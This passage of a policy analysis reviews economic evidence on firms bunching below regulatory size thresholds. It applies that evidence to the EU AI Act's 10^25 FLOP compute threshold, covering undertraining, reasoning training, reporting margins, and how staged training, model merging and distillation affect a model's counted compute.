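Jysmä and colleagues tested the idea on a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms that recorded more than €50,500 a year in depreciation on equipment and buildings paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. While the threshold was in force, there were 18% fewer firms above it than there would otherwise have been, and the shortage extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. The model used data from before the threshold was removed to predict how firms would be distributed without it, and the distribution after the removal closely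 matched the prediction.

The tax also lowered employment, capital and output in affected firms by about 10%. A conventional before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the threshold found almost no effect, because it treated firms that had stayed small to avoid the tax as unaffected.

This mechanism fits the American revenue threshold for AI developers better than the compute thresholds. A company's revenue builds on the previous year's, but a developer can make each new model as large as it can afford. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP this year can still do a training run ten times larger next year.

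### Listed companies and the value of their shares

American listed companies face different rules depending on their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. From 1992, small companies with a float below $25 million could publish shorter and simpler reports. Since 2002, companies below $75 million have not had to hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. Since 2012, newly listed companies have lost several exemptions if their float exceeds $700 million.

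Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching below all three regulatory thresholds for companies' public float. The data, described in an earlier draft, come from companies' annual reports for 1994 to 2018. The distribution of floats was smooth around each threshold in years when its rule did not apply, and around three arbitrary values that never triggered any rule.

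Companies lowered their float without changing their business. Those just below a threshold borrowed more and paid out more to shareholders. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the float counts for regulation, but not in the third. Their investment, total assets and profitability stayed the same.

Ewens and colleagues estimated the cost of the rules using earlier estimates of how much value a company loses by carrying more debt than it would like. For the marginal company, this loss equals the cost of complying. By this measure, each set of rules costs companies near its threshold 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value.

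They estimate a total of 4.3% for the median listed company, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how they assume costs change with company size. This estimate is less certain because most companies are far from any threshold. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, reports that regulatory costs explain only about 7.3% of the decline in companies going public.

The bunching at $75 million was fairly small. It appeared mostly between 2003 and 2009 and had virtually disappeared by 2010–15, although the threshold remained. Ewens and colleagues measured the bunching for 2003–07, so their estimate for this threshold describes the period when companies avoided it most. The bunching may have declined because compliance became cheaper with practice, or because growing companies cannot hold down their value for long. Ewens expects these companies to cross the threshold eventually.

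Very light duties produced no bunching. Before 2012, companies did not cluster below $700 million, because the only notable benefit of staying under it was 15 extra days to file reports.

### Banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created two thresholds for banks. Above $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments, and report to a new consumer protection agency. Above $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan how it would be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

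Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, studied about 40,000 quarterly reports from banks with more than $1 billion in assets between 2001 and 2019. Banks bunched below both thresholds after 2010 but not before. They did not cluster at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the pattern. The bunching also shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

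Alvero and colleagues express the cost of a threshold as a share τ of a bank's profits:

τ = 1 − (1 + Δ)e^(−Δ)

Here Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the marginal bank's chosen size without the rule to the threshold. When Δ is small, τ is roughly half the square of Δ, much as in the example of AI developers at 10^25 FLOP.

They estimate that the rules cost 0.41% of profits at $10 billion and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. Under the formula, these costs imply that the marginal banks would have had about $11 billion and $52.4 billion in assets. A bank with $50 billion pays about $4.2 million a year for both sets of rules, roughly the salaries of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates in surveys are usually much higher.

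The reduction in bank lending did little harm to the wider economy, lowering the output of firms that depend on banks by about 0.02%. The French loss from people working in the wrong firms is the same percentage when wages are flexible. Most of the much larger French total comes from compliance spending and unemployment. A conspicuous spike can therefore appear even when bunching itself wastes very little.

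Banks and their customers also found ways around the $10 billion threshold that would not show up in a graph of bank sizes. Financial technology companies often offer cards and accounts through partner banks. The International Center for Law and Economics (2026) points out that these companies can avoid the cap on debit card fees, however large they grow, as long as each partner bank stays below $10 billion. The threshold does not rise with inflation, and the number of institutions above it has grown from about 80 to about 130.

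Regulators also average a bank's assets over the past four quarters for stress tests, but count only its year-end assets for the fee cap. A bank can avoid the fee cap by selling assets in December and buying them back in January, but it must stay small for longer to avoid stress tests.

### Spanish firms and the tax inspectors

Spain's Large Taxpayers' Unit, a special tax office, oversees firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, auditing them more often and asking them for more information. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms bunch below this threshold to avoid the closer attention. An earlier version, *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (2013), used accounts from almost all Spanish firms for 1999–2007 and estimated that the marginal firm cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5%, so a firm with nearly €6.5 million in sales could report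 €6 million.

Bunching was stronger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, even though records make sales harder to hide. Extra inspectors are a greater threat to firms in these industries because they can trace sales through customers' invoices, so these firms gain more by staying below the cut-off. Bunching was also stronger in the boom years up to 2007 than in the recession that followed.

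Closer scrutiny by an AI regulator would likewise worry a developer with weak safety testing more than one whose testing is sound.

### Mergers below the notification line

American companies must notify the competition authorities before completing a merger above a certain value, which changes every year and was $126.4 million in 2025. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* reports that 59.3% of American technology deals between 2013 and 2024 fell below the threshold. One deal in 2022 was worth 99.5% of that year's threshold, and one in 2023 was worth 98.7%.

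These are weak evidence of careful deal-making, although the digest treats them as signs of it. The digest is based on the largest deals below the threshold, and among hundreds of deals, the largest is likely to be close to the threshold by chance. A proper test would check whether there is an excess of deals just below the threshold, and whether that excess moves with the threshold each year.

Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) offers better evidence that the merger notification threshold matters, although it studies which mergers take place rather than bunching in their prices. In 2001, the United States raised this threshold to $50 million, which exempted many smaller mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and more of these mergers were between direct competitors.

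Buyers can avoid notification without choosing a smaller target. They can defer part of the price or tie it to future milestones, which may lower the value that counts towards the threshold. They can also license a company's technology and hire its staff instead of buying the company. The Milken Institute cites Microsoft's $650 million arrangement with Inflection and Google's $2.7 billion licensing agreement with Character.AI, both AI start-ups. Both amounts were far above the threshold, so a search for bunching just below it would not find these deals.

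### Cars at fuel-economy and weight steps

Some cut-offs apply to products rather than companies. The United States taxes new cars with poor fuel economy, but cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better are exempt. At 22.4 the tax is $1,000, and it rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that manufacturers fine-tune their cars to land just on the favourable side of these steps. The changes do improve fuel economy, but often only by enough to reach the next step.

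In Japan, each car had to meet a fuel-economy target that became easier in steps as the car's weight increased, so a manufacturer could qualify for a lower target by adding a few kilograms. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found clusters of cars just above the weight steps. When the government moved the steps, the clusters moved with them, which is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering.

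By one estimate, Japan's fuel-economy rule made about 10% of the country's cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars tend to burn more fuel, which partly defeated the rule's purpose, and to do more harm to others in a crash.

### Which measure is most like training compute?

Of the examples in this section, the weight of Japanese cars is the closest to training compute. A manufacturer sets the weight of each car model separately at the design stage and can adjust it in small steps, much as an AI developer can adjust compute by choosing how many tokens to train on. A firm that wants to employ fewer people, or a bank that wants to hold fewer assets, has to change the whole business.

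Regulators also use both weight and compute as proxies, weight for fuel use and compute for dangerous capabilities. Companies can change the proxy in whatever way costs them least, even if fuel use or dangerous capabilities hardly change.

Compute is harder to check than the weight of a car, which an official can measure on a scale. In this respect it is more like the French headcount, which employers calculated themselves under a complicated definition and outsiders lacked the records to correct. But AI developers face a stronger deterrent than French employers did, because the European Commission can demand information and fine them.

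The margin for error matters more for compute than for any of the other measures. The French firms that bunched would otherwise have had up to about 59 employees, roughly 20% above 49. The marginal Spanish firm would have been about 8% above its threshold, and the marginal banks about 10% and 5%. These distances are all smaller than the 30% error that the Commission accepts in an estimate of training compute, so an AI developer equally close to its threshold might be able to get below it by lowering its estimate without reducing the training run.

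## What would a developer lose by training less?

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is undertraining, which means planning a smaller training run or ending one early. The developer of the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example could do this by stopping at 16.6 trillion training tokens instead of 18.3 trillion.

A developer that trains less gets a slightly worse model. The developer can estimate how much worse from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to hundreds of smaller training runs. These formulas estimate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it was not trained on.

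### The effect on loss

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a recent formula for developers who divide their compute in the best way between a larger model and more text:

L = c / C^(1/6) + L₀

The predicted loss is L = c/C^(1/6) + L₀, where C is the training compute and L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For Farseer, a set of 404 experimental runs from 2025, Liu and Gore found c = 1590 and L₀ = 1.52. At 10^25 FLOP, C^(1/6) is about 14,700, so the predicted loss is 0.11 + 1.52 = 1.63. A model with this loss is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 5.10 equally likely tokens. Doubling the compute lowers that number to 5.04.

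The table shows how much the predicted loss rises when a developer cuts a planned run to 10^25 FLOP. The second fit uses older runs from 2022 and has c = 1710 and L₀ = 1.76.

| Planned run | Cut | Rise in loss, 2025 runs | Rise in loss, 2022 runs | Rise in loss, formula without L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 × 10^25 | 10% | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | One third | 0.44% | 0.41% | 2.0% |
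| 2 × 10^25 | Half | 0.73% | 0.68% | 3.4% |

The last column uses a simpler formula without L₀, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.048). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists this exponent for two earlier studies. The formula treats all loss as removable, so its penalties are four to five times larger.

The version with L₀ has a better record at large scale. OpenAI used a formula of this kind to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Liu and Gore's formula also has to be extrapolated a long way to reach 10^25 FLOP, since the largest runs it is based on used roughly 2,000 times less compute.

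These percentages look small partly because most of the loss is unavoidable. Halving the compute raises the avoidable part by 12%. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that abilities can jump, or appear to jump, while loss falls gradually. A 0.4% rise in loss might make no difference to most users but still leave the model without a particular skill.

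Halving a run from 2 × 10^25 FLOP raises the predicted loss by 0.012, which equals about six months of OpenAI's progress at its pace from 2022 to early 2026, or about four weeks at its pace after that. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code and Liu and Gore used other text.

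### Cutting compute without raising the loss

Some developers could get below the threshold without increasing predicted loss by training a larger model on less text. Under the best-known scaling law, published in 2022 and named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss within a fixed training budget. Many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to serve to customers.

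The model in the example has 100 billion parameters and 18.3 trillion training tokens, or 183 tokens per parameter. Liu and Gore also give a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens. With their values for the 2025 runs, it predicts that a model with 243 billion parameters and 5.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss. Training that model would take 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third less than the model in the example and well below the threshold.

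The larger model would cost about 2.4 times as much to run, because the computation needed to produce each token grows with the number of parameters. For a model with few users, the added running cost could still be lower than the cost of complying with the extra duties.

The exact figures are uncertain because formulas of this type are least reliable when a model is very small or very large relative to the amount of text it is trained on. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinchilla law and found errors of several percent in such cases. They attribute the errors to the law's assumption that model size and the amount of text affect loss independently. Liu and Gore's formula makes the same assumption.

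Videau and colleagues' replacement for the Chinchilla law lets the effects of model size and training data interact. In the hardest test on their own runs, predicting the loss of models far larger than those used for fitting, it reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. At the scale of the largest models, the two laws can give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla law fits poorly at the extremes.

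An error of several percent is larger than any penalty in the first two columns of the table. But two similar runs of nearly the same size should have similar errors, which mostly cancel when a developer compares them. The estimated penalty for a small cut is therefore more reliable than the claim that a very different design would do equally well.

### Gains from reasoning training

Scaling laws of this kind cover only pre-training. Developers then train the model further, and much of this work is now reasoning training, in which the model practises solving problems step by step and learns from the results.

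In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that reasoning training improves a model more per FLOP than further pre-training does. The article's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

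According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Liu and Gore's formula supports this, since 10% more compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.1%. However, reasoning training did not produce the whole gain, because o1 also spends longer on each question. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute figures, and Epoch AI is only guessing that o1 was developed from GPT-4o.

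DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Over 8,000 training steps, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

Reasoning training counts toward the EU threshold, because the European Commission includes all compute that directly updates a model's parameters. But a developer can make room for it by doing less pre-training. For example, it could use 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a fifth as much for reasoning training, the same ratio as R1-Zero, for a total of 9.96 × 10^24. The predicted pre-training loss would be about 0.2% higher than if the developer used all 10^25 FLOP for pre-training.

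A rival above the threshold can add reasoning training too, so a developer that stays below it can't catch up by doing the same. But the developer can overtake the models that lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law.

Evidence from 2026 supports the case for reasoning training, but pre-training still matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A developer's pre-training loss therefore leaves out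 much of what its finished model can do. But Cotra and Denain's figures show that pre-training has also improved much faster since early 2026.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Spending more when the model is in use

A developer can also compensate for a smaller training run by using more computation on each request after the model is finished, for example by having it produce many answers and then pick the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training this can replace.

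The baseline is the computation per request of a model whose size and amount of training data are in the best proportion. Using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request generally lets a developer reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, more computation per request usually stops improving performance. In mathematics and coding, however, using 100,000 to a million times more reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, probably because software can often check which of many answers is right.

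By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used 1,000 times more computation per request. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the first model would fall below it and the second above it. Pistillo and Villalobos read the AI Act as not counting computation at the time of use toward the threshold. They warn that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

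A small cut in training compute takes much less to offset than a large one. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many answers improved results as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, a model trained with half the compute would need to generate about 2.7 times as many answers to do equally well.

Whether this saves money depends on how many people use the model. A developer that stopped at 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25 would save about $17 million in computing and, on the earlier assumption, $1.7 million in compliance costs. Assuming both models cost the same per answer, these savings would cover the extra answers only if running the larger model would have cost less than $11 million over its lifetime. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the expense of the extra answers may make this approach less concerning than it first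 appears. But a developer could reserve the extra computation for difficult questions, or for customers who pay for it.

Other improvements need no extra training. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 model performs much better when it can use tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model far better at programming by giving it access to software and data.

### Reporting a lower estimate

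A developer may be able to report compute below the threshold without training less. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, and one reported just below the threshold may have used almost 1.3 × 10^25.

The assumed chip speed alone can change an estimate of training compute by 30%. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 26 days at 40% of their peak speed performed 9 × 10^24 operations. At 52%, they would have performed 1.17 × 10^25. An engineer might reasonably expect either speed before training begins. Under Liu and Gore's formula, the extra 30% of compute lowers the loss by about 0.3%.

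The margin covers only honest errors, so a provider that knows its total was 1.17 × 10^25 cannot report 9 × 10^24. The uncertainty also shrinks as training proceeds. For a dense model, the developer eventually knows the number of parameters and tokens and can calculate the total much more precisely.

A provider still has some leeway in choosing between the two estimation methods. If one method gives 1.05 × 10^25 and the other 9.5 × 10^24, the results differ by about 10%, but only the first puts the model in the upper tier. The provider could defend the lower figure as accurate even if it chose that method to stay out of the upper tier.

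A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, so possibly nobody outside the company will examine the estimate. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Heim and Koessler suggest that companies renting out computing power could help verify totals, since they can measure how much a customer used without seeing the model or its training data.

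The possible penalties are large compared with the gain. For a smaller company, the maximum fine of €15 million is close to the cost of the compute for a training run at the threshold. The penalties should deter false reporting more than optimistic assumptions, because the Commission would find it harder to prove that the assumptions were dishonest.

### Efficiency or avoidance?

Developers have good reasons to use less compute even without a law. The policy writer Dean Ball raised this objection to compute thresholds in April 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He contrasts AI with banking, where size-based rules also distort behaviour but companies generally want to grow. Compute is an expense that businesses already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

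Ball's examples include a new training method said to reduce compute use by up to 10% and a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. More recently, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute rather than more compute.

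An outsider cannot tell from one model whether its developer was saving money or avoiding the law. A company that trains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have found a better method, run out of budget or wanted to stay out of the systemic-risk tier, and all three may be true. Many models together are more informative, because cost-cutting alone gives developers no reason to prefer 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 and so should not produce a cluster just below the threshold.

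Other critics worry more about the result than the motive. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned in 2024 that the EU threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) similarly predicts that developers may limit training compute and use other techniques to recover the lost performance. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

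Cohere supports its case with small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the threshold counts compute, not parameters, and a small model trained on enough text can use a lot of compute. Llama 3 was also newer, so its advantage may reflect improvements in methods over time rather than how much performance a developer can recover after cutting compute from a training run today.

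Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because, with a given method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so usually a less dangerous one. They regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than circumvention, but accept that regulators may have to adjust the threshold.

Scaling laws predict that training a model with less compute makes it less capable, but the difference is small near the threshold. A developer that cuts a run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP avoids every duty of the upper tier, while the model's predicted loss rises by less than half a percent. That difference is probably too small to change whether the model needs a safety evaluation.

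Defenders also say that critics expect too much of the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, presents the threshold as a first filter. Regulators would require tests of every model above it and impose restrictions only where the tests revealed danger. If reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability, lawmakers could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model.

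Transformer adds that the leading companies are committed to scale, so the most serious new dangers will probably appear first in models far above any threshold. Later events at OpenAI fit this view. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the sudden fall in the company's loss in 2026 to a return to larger pre-training runs after two years in which it had failed to scale them up. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is right, OpenAI resumed scaling as soon as it could.

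Transformer also doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument is weaker for the EU threshold, where the compute for a training run costs about $17 million and a developer can get below the threshold without lying.

The filter defence also only partly fits the EU's rules. In the scheme Transformer describes, crossing the line leads to tests, and further requirements depend on the results, whereas in the EU all the upper tier's duties apply as soon as a model crosses the line. A lighter first step would give developers close to the line less reason to stay below it.

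## Does compute spent in other runs or on other models count?

A developer that wants to train with more than 10^25 FLOP but avoid the extra duties could split the work among several runs, or build on what an existing model has learned. Whether the finished model stays below the threshold depends on which compute the law counts together.

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is data generated by a model, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. Under an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

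### What the EU total includes

| Compute spent on | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
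| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Weights are the parameters a model has learned. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning so that the other model can learn which answers are better.

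Broadly, compute counts if it shaped the final model's weights or produced private data for its training, but not if it only taught the developer's staff something. A developer close to the threshold can therefore run many small experiments to find the best training method, and only the run that uses this method adds to the total. Leaving out evaluations also makes sense, because counting them would give that developer a reason to test its model less.

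Compute used to generate private data counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold but not toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, which includes only compute that directly updates parameters.

Many of these rules resemble the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They recommend counting all computation by default, because training methods change too quickly for a fixed list of techniques. In doubtful cases, they propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

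Whether compute used to generate training data counts matters for models that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move during training and about 10^11 to learn from it. A total limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of this compute. Language models trained to reason also generate many answers before learning from them, and under the Commission's rules these answers appear to count as private synthetic data.

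Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. They compare such data to text written by people, which also has value beyond a single training run. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced a dataset, or how much compute each sample took, since one developer may keep the best of 10 generated answers and another the best of 100.

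Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, and the Commission followed the recital. It included discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 must count the compute for all 100. It exempted public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A developer can therefore lower its total by publishing the data it generates, though its rivals can then use the data too.

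The study also suggests that providers need not track minor steps in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total compute. A step far below that share can still improve a model. When the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model, and increased the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let the regulator ask for figures on such a step if it raised safety concerns.

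The argument for accepting a 20% exemption is that compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. Near a threshold, though, the exemption could decide which rules apply. A provider that counted 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and left out the permitted fifth of its total could have used almost 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's annex has no such exemption.

### Splitting a run into stages

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and then trains it further with another 5 × 10^24. Each stage is below the 10^25 threshold, but the European Commission counts both toward the same model, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

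This follows from the lifecycle rule, under which everything the provider does to develop a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. A new name or version number does not restart the count. The developer in the example would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the second stage would take the total over the threshold, and comply with the upper tier's duties for a model already on sale.

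The Commission's first draft, from April 2025, was less strict about this. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the draft treated a second large pre-training run by the same company as the start of a distinct model. When a company changed its own model, the draft also applied a test based on one-third of the original compute. A developer might have argued that each large stage created a new model with its own compute total. The final version applies the one-third test only to changes made by other companies.

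If the second stage starts from the first model's weights, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP used to produce them also count towards the resulting model's total under the rule on reused weights. This would apply even if the developer described the second stage as a new pre-training run, and therefore as the start of a new model's lifecycle. To start the count from zero, the developer would have to discard the weights and repeat the training.

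The recital refers to improvements before deployment, so a provider could argue that it does not cover training after the first release. But the provider carries out that training before it deploys the updated version, and the Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life.

### Merging models trained in parallel

A developer could instead train several models side by side and merge them, averaging or otherwise combining their weights into one new set. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them, so merging two models that were each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and share no earlier training gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

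If the models share earlier training, Erben and colleagues would count the shared part once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 2 × 10^24 each, and merges them. The merged model then counts at 9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Counting the base twice would give 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission's annex does not address this case directly, but counting the base once is the more natural reading, since the developer performed those operations only once.

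Erben and colleagues worry that strict rules could discourage merging models, which is standard practice at some companies. Because a merged model's abilities do not grow in proportion to the compute used to train its parts, they recommend a lenient rule for mixture-of-experts models, which contain several subnetworks and use only some of them for each token. If a developer assembles such a model from existing ones, only the compute used to train the largest would count.

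The Commission's rule on reused weights is stricter than the study's proposal. Three models trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and then combined in this way, would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule but 4 × 10^24 under the study's. Compute from any joint training afterwards is added. Erben and colleagues concede that their proposal could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence that this would become common, and suggested that regulators count the sum of the models' compute if it did.

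A developer can avoid having to add its models' compute together by keeping the models separate. For example, it could train one model for programming and another for medicine, each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and offer both through a chatbot that sends each question to the more suitable one. Erben and colleagues would not add the two models' compute together, because no step combines the models' parameters and such a combination rarely has abilities that neither model has alone. The Commission's annex does not mention such systems.

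This kind of splitting is inefficient because both models need general language skills. The developer has to do much of the same training twice, and neither model benefits from the full 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Dividing the work among companies

Hiring another company for part of the training does not reduce the compute total, because the lifecycle rule covers development done on the provider's behalf as well as by the provider. The company that markets the model under its own name is the provider, even if it trained nothing itself.

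Companies might also train a model together as a consortium. The European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, although in some cases the provider might be the consortium itself. In either case, the compute each member contributes counts toward the model's total. If three companies each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP to training the same weights, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

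The position is different if the companies are independent. Suppose one publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 5 × 10^24. The rule on reused weights puts the result above the threshold. But the second company is a downstream modifier, so a separate test, the one-third criterion, determines whether it becomes responsible for the model.

Companies can also divide the work by trading data. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for data that someone else generated, so a developer that buys such data must count the compute used to produce it. The developer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller discarded. UltraFeedback, a project that created training data about which answers people prefer, used 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues see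 this as another reason to leave synthetic data out of the count, and argue that the rules should treat the data a developer generates and the data it buys the same way.

### A worked example of distillation

In distillation, the stronger model is known as the "teacher" and the model that learns from it as the "student". Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher has 400 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so producing a trillion tokens requires

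2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer keeps these tokens private and mixes them with ordinary text to train a 50-billion-parameter student on a total of 13.3 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's counted compute is therefore 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, although training its teacher took three times the threshold.

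Small changes in how the developer makes the student can change the total a great deal:

| How the developer makes the student | Compute that counts |
|---|---|
| Trains it on a trillion private tokens from the teacher | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Publishes the teacher's tokens and then trains on them | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Generates ten trillion private tokens and keeps the best trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
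| Starts from the teacher's weights and trains on the private tokens | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

With these numbers, the student crosses the threshold once the teacher has generated more than 7.5 trillion private tokens for it. A developer that filters its data heavily might therefore reach the threshold through data generation alone.

As the last row shows, how much of a teacher model's training compute counts toward its student depends on how the developer makes the student. All of it counts if the developer cuts down the teacher's network and trains what remains, but none of it counts if the student starts with random weights and is trained on the teacher's output. Students made by these two methods might still end up with similar abilities.

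The same gap exists between successive generations of models. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use it to write training data for a second model of the same size, and use the second to help train a third. Each model can stay below 10^25 FLOP if it starts with new weights and generating its private training data does not take too much compute.

The lifecycle rule might limit this. In explaining the rule, the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it interprets "model" broadly. If the same company made both the teacher and the student, a regulator could therefore argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher's lifecycle and so belongs in the systemic-risk tier too.

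That argument is weaker for the student in the example, because it has a large pre-training run and the annex expressly excludes the compute used to train a parent model. It is stronger for a student that a developer produces quickly from a teacher, without a run that builds general abilities from scratch. The guidelines do not define the boundary between these cases. The Commission can also designate a student whose abilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of its total compute.

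### Is an unreleased teacher covered?

The developer might use the teacher only inside the company. EU duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, usually by supplying it to customers. But under the European Commission's guidelines and its *General FAQ*, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

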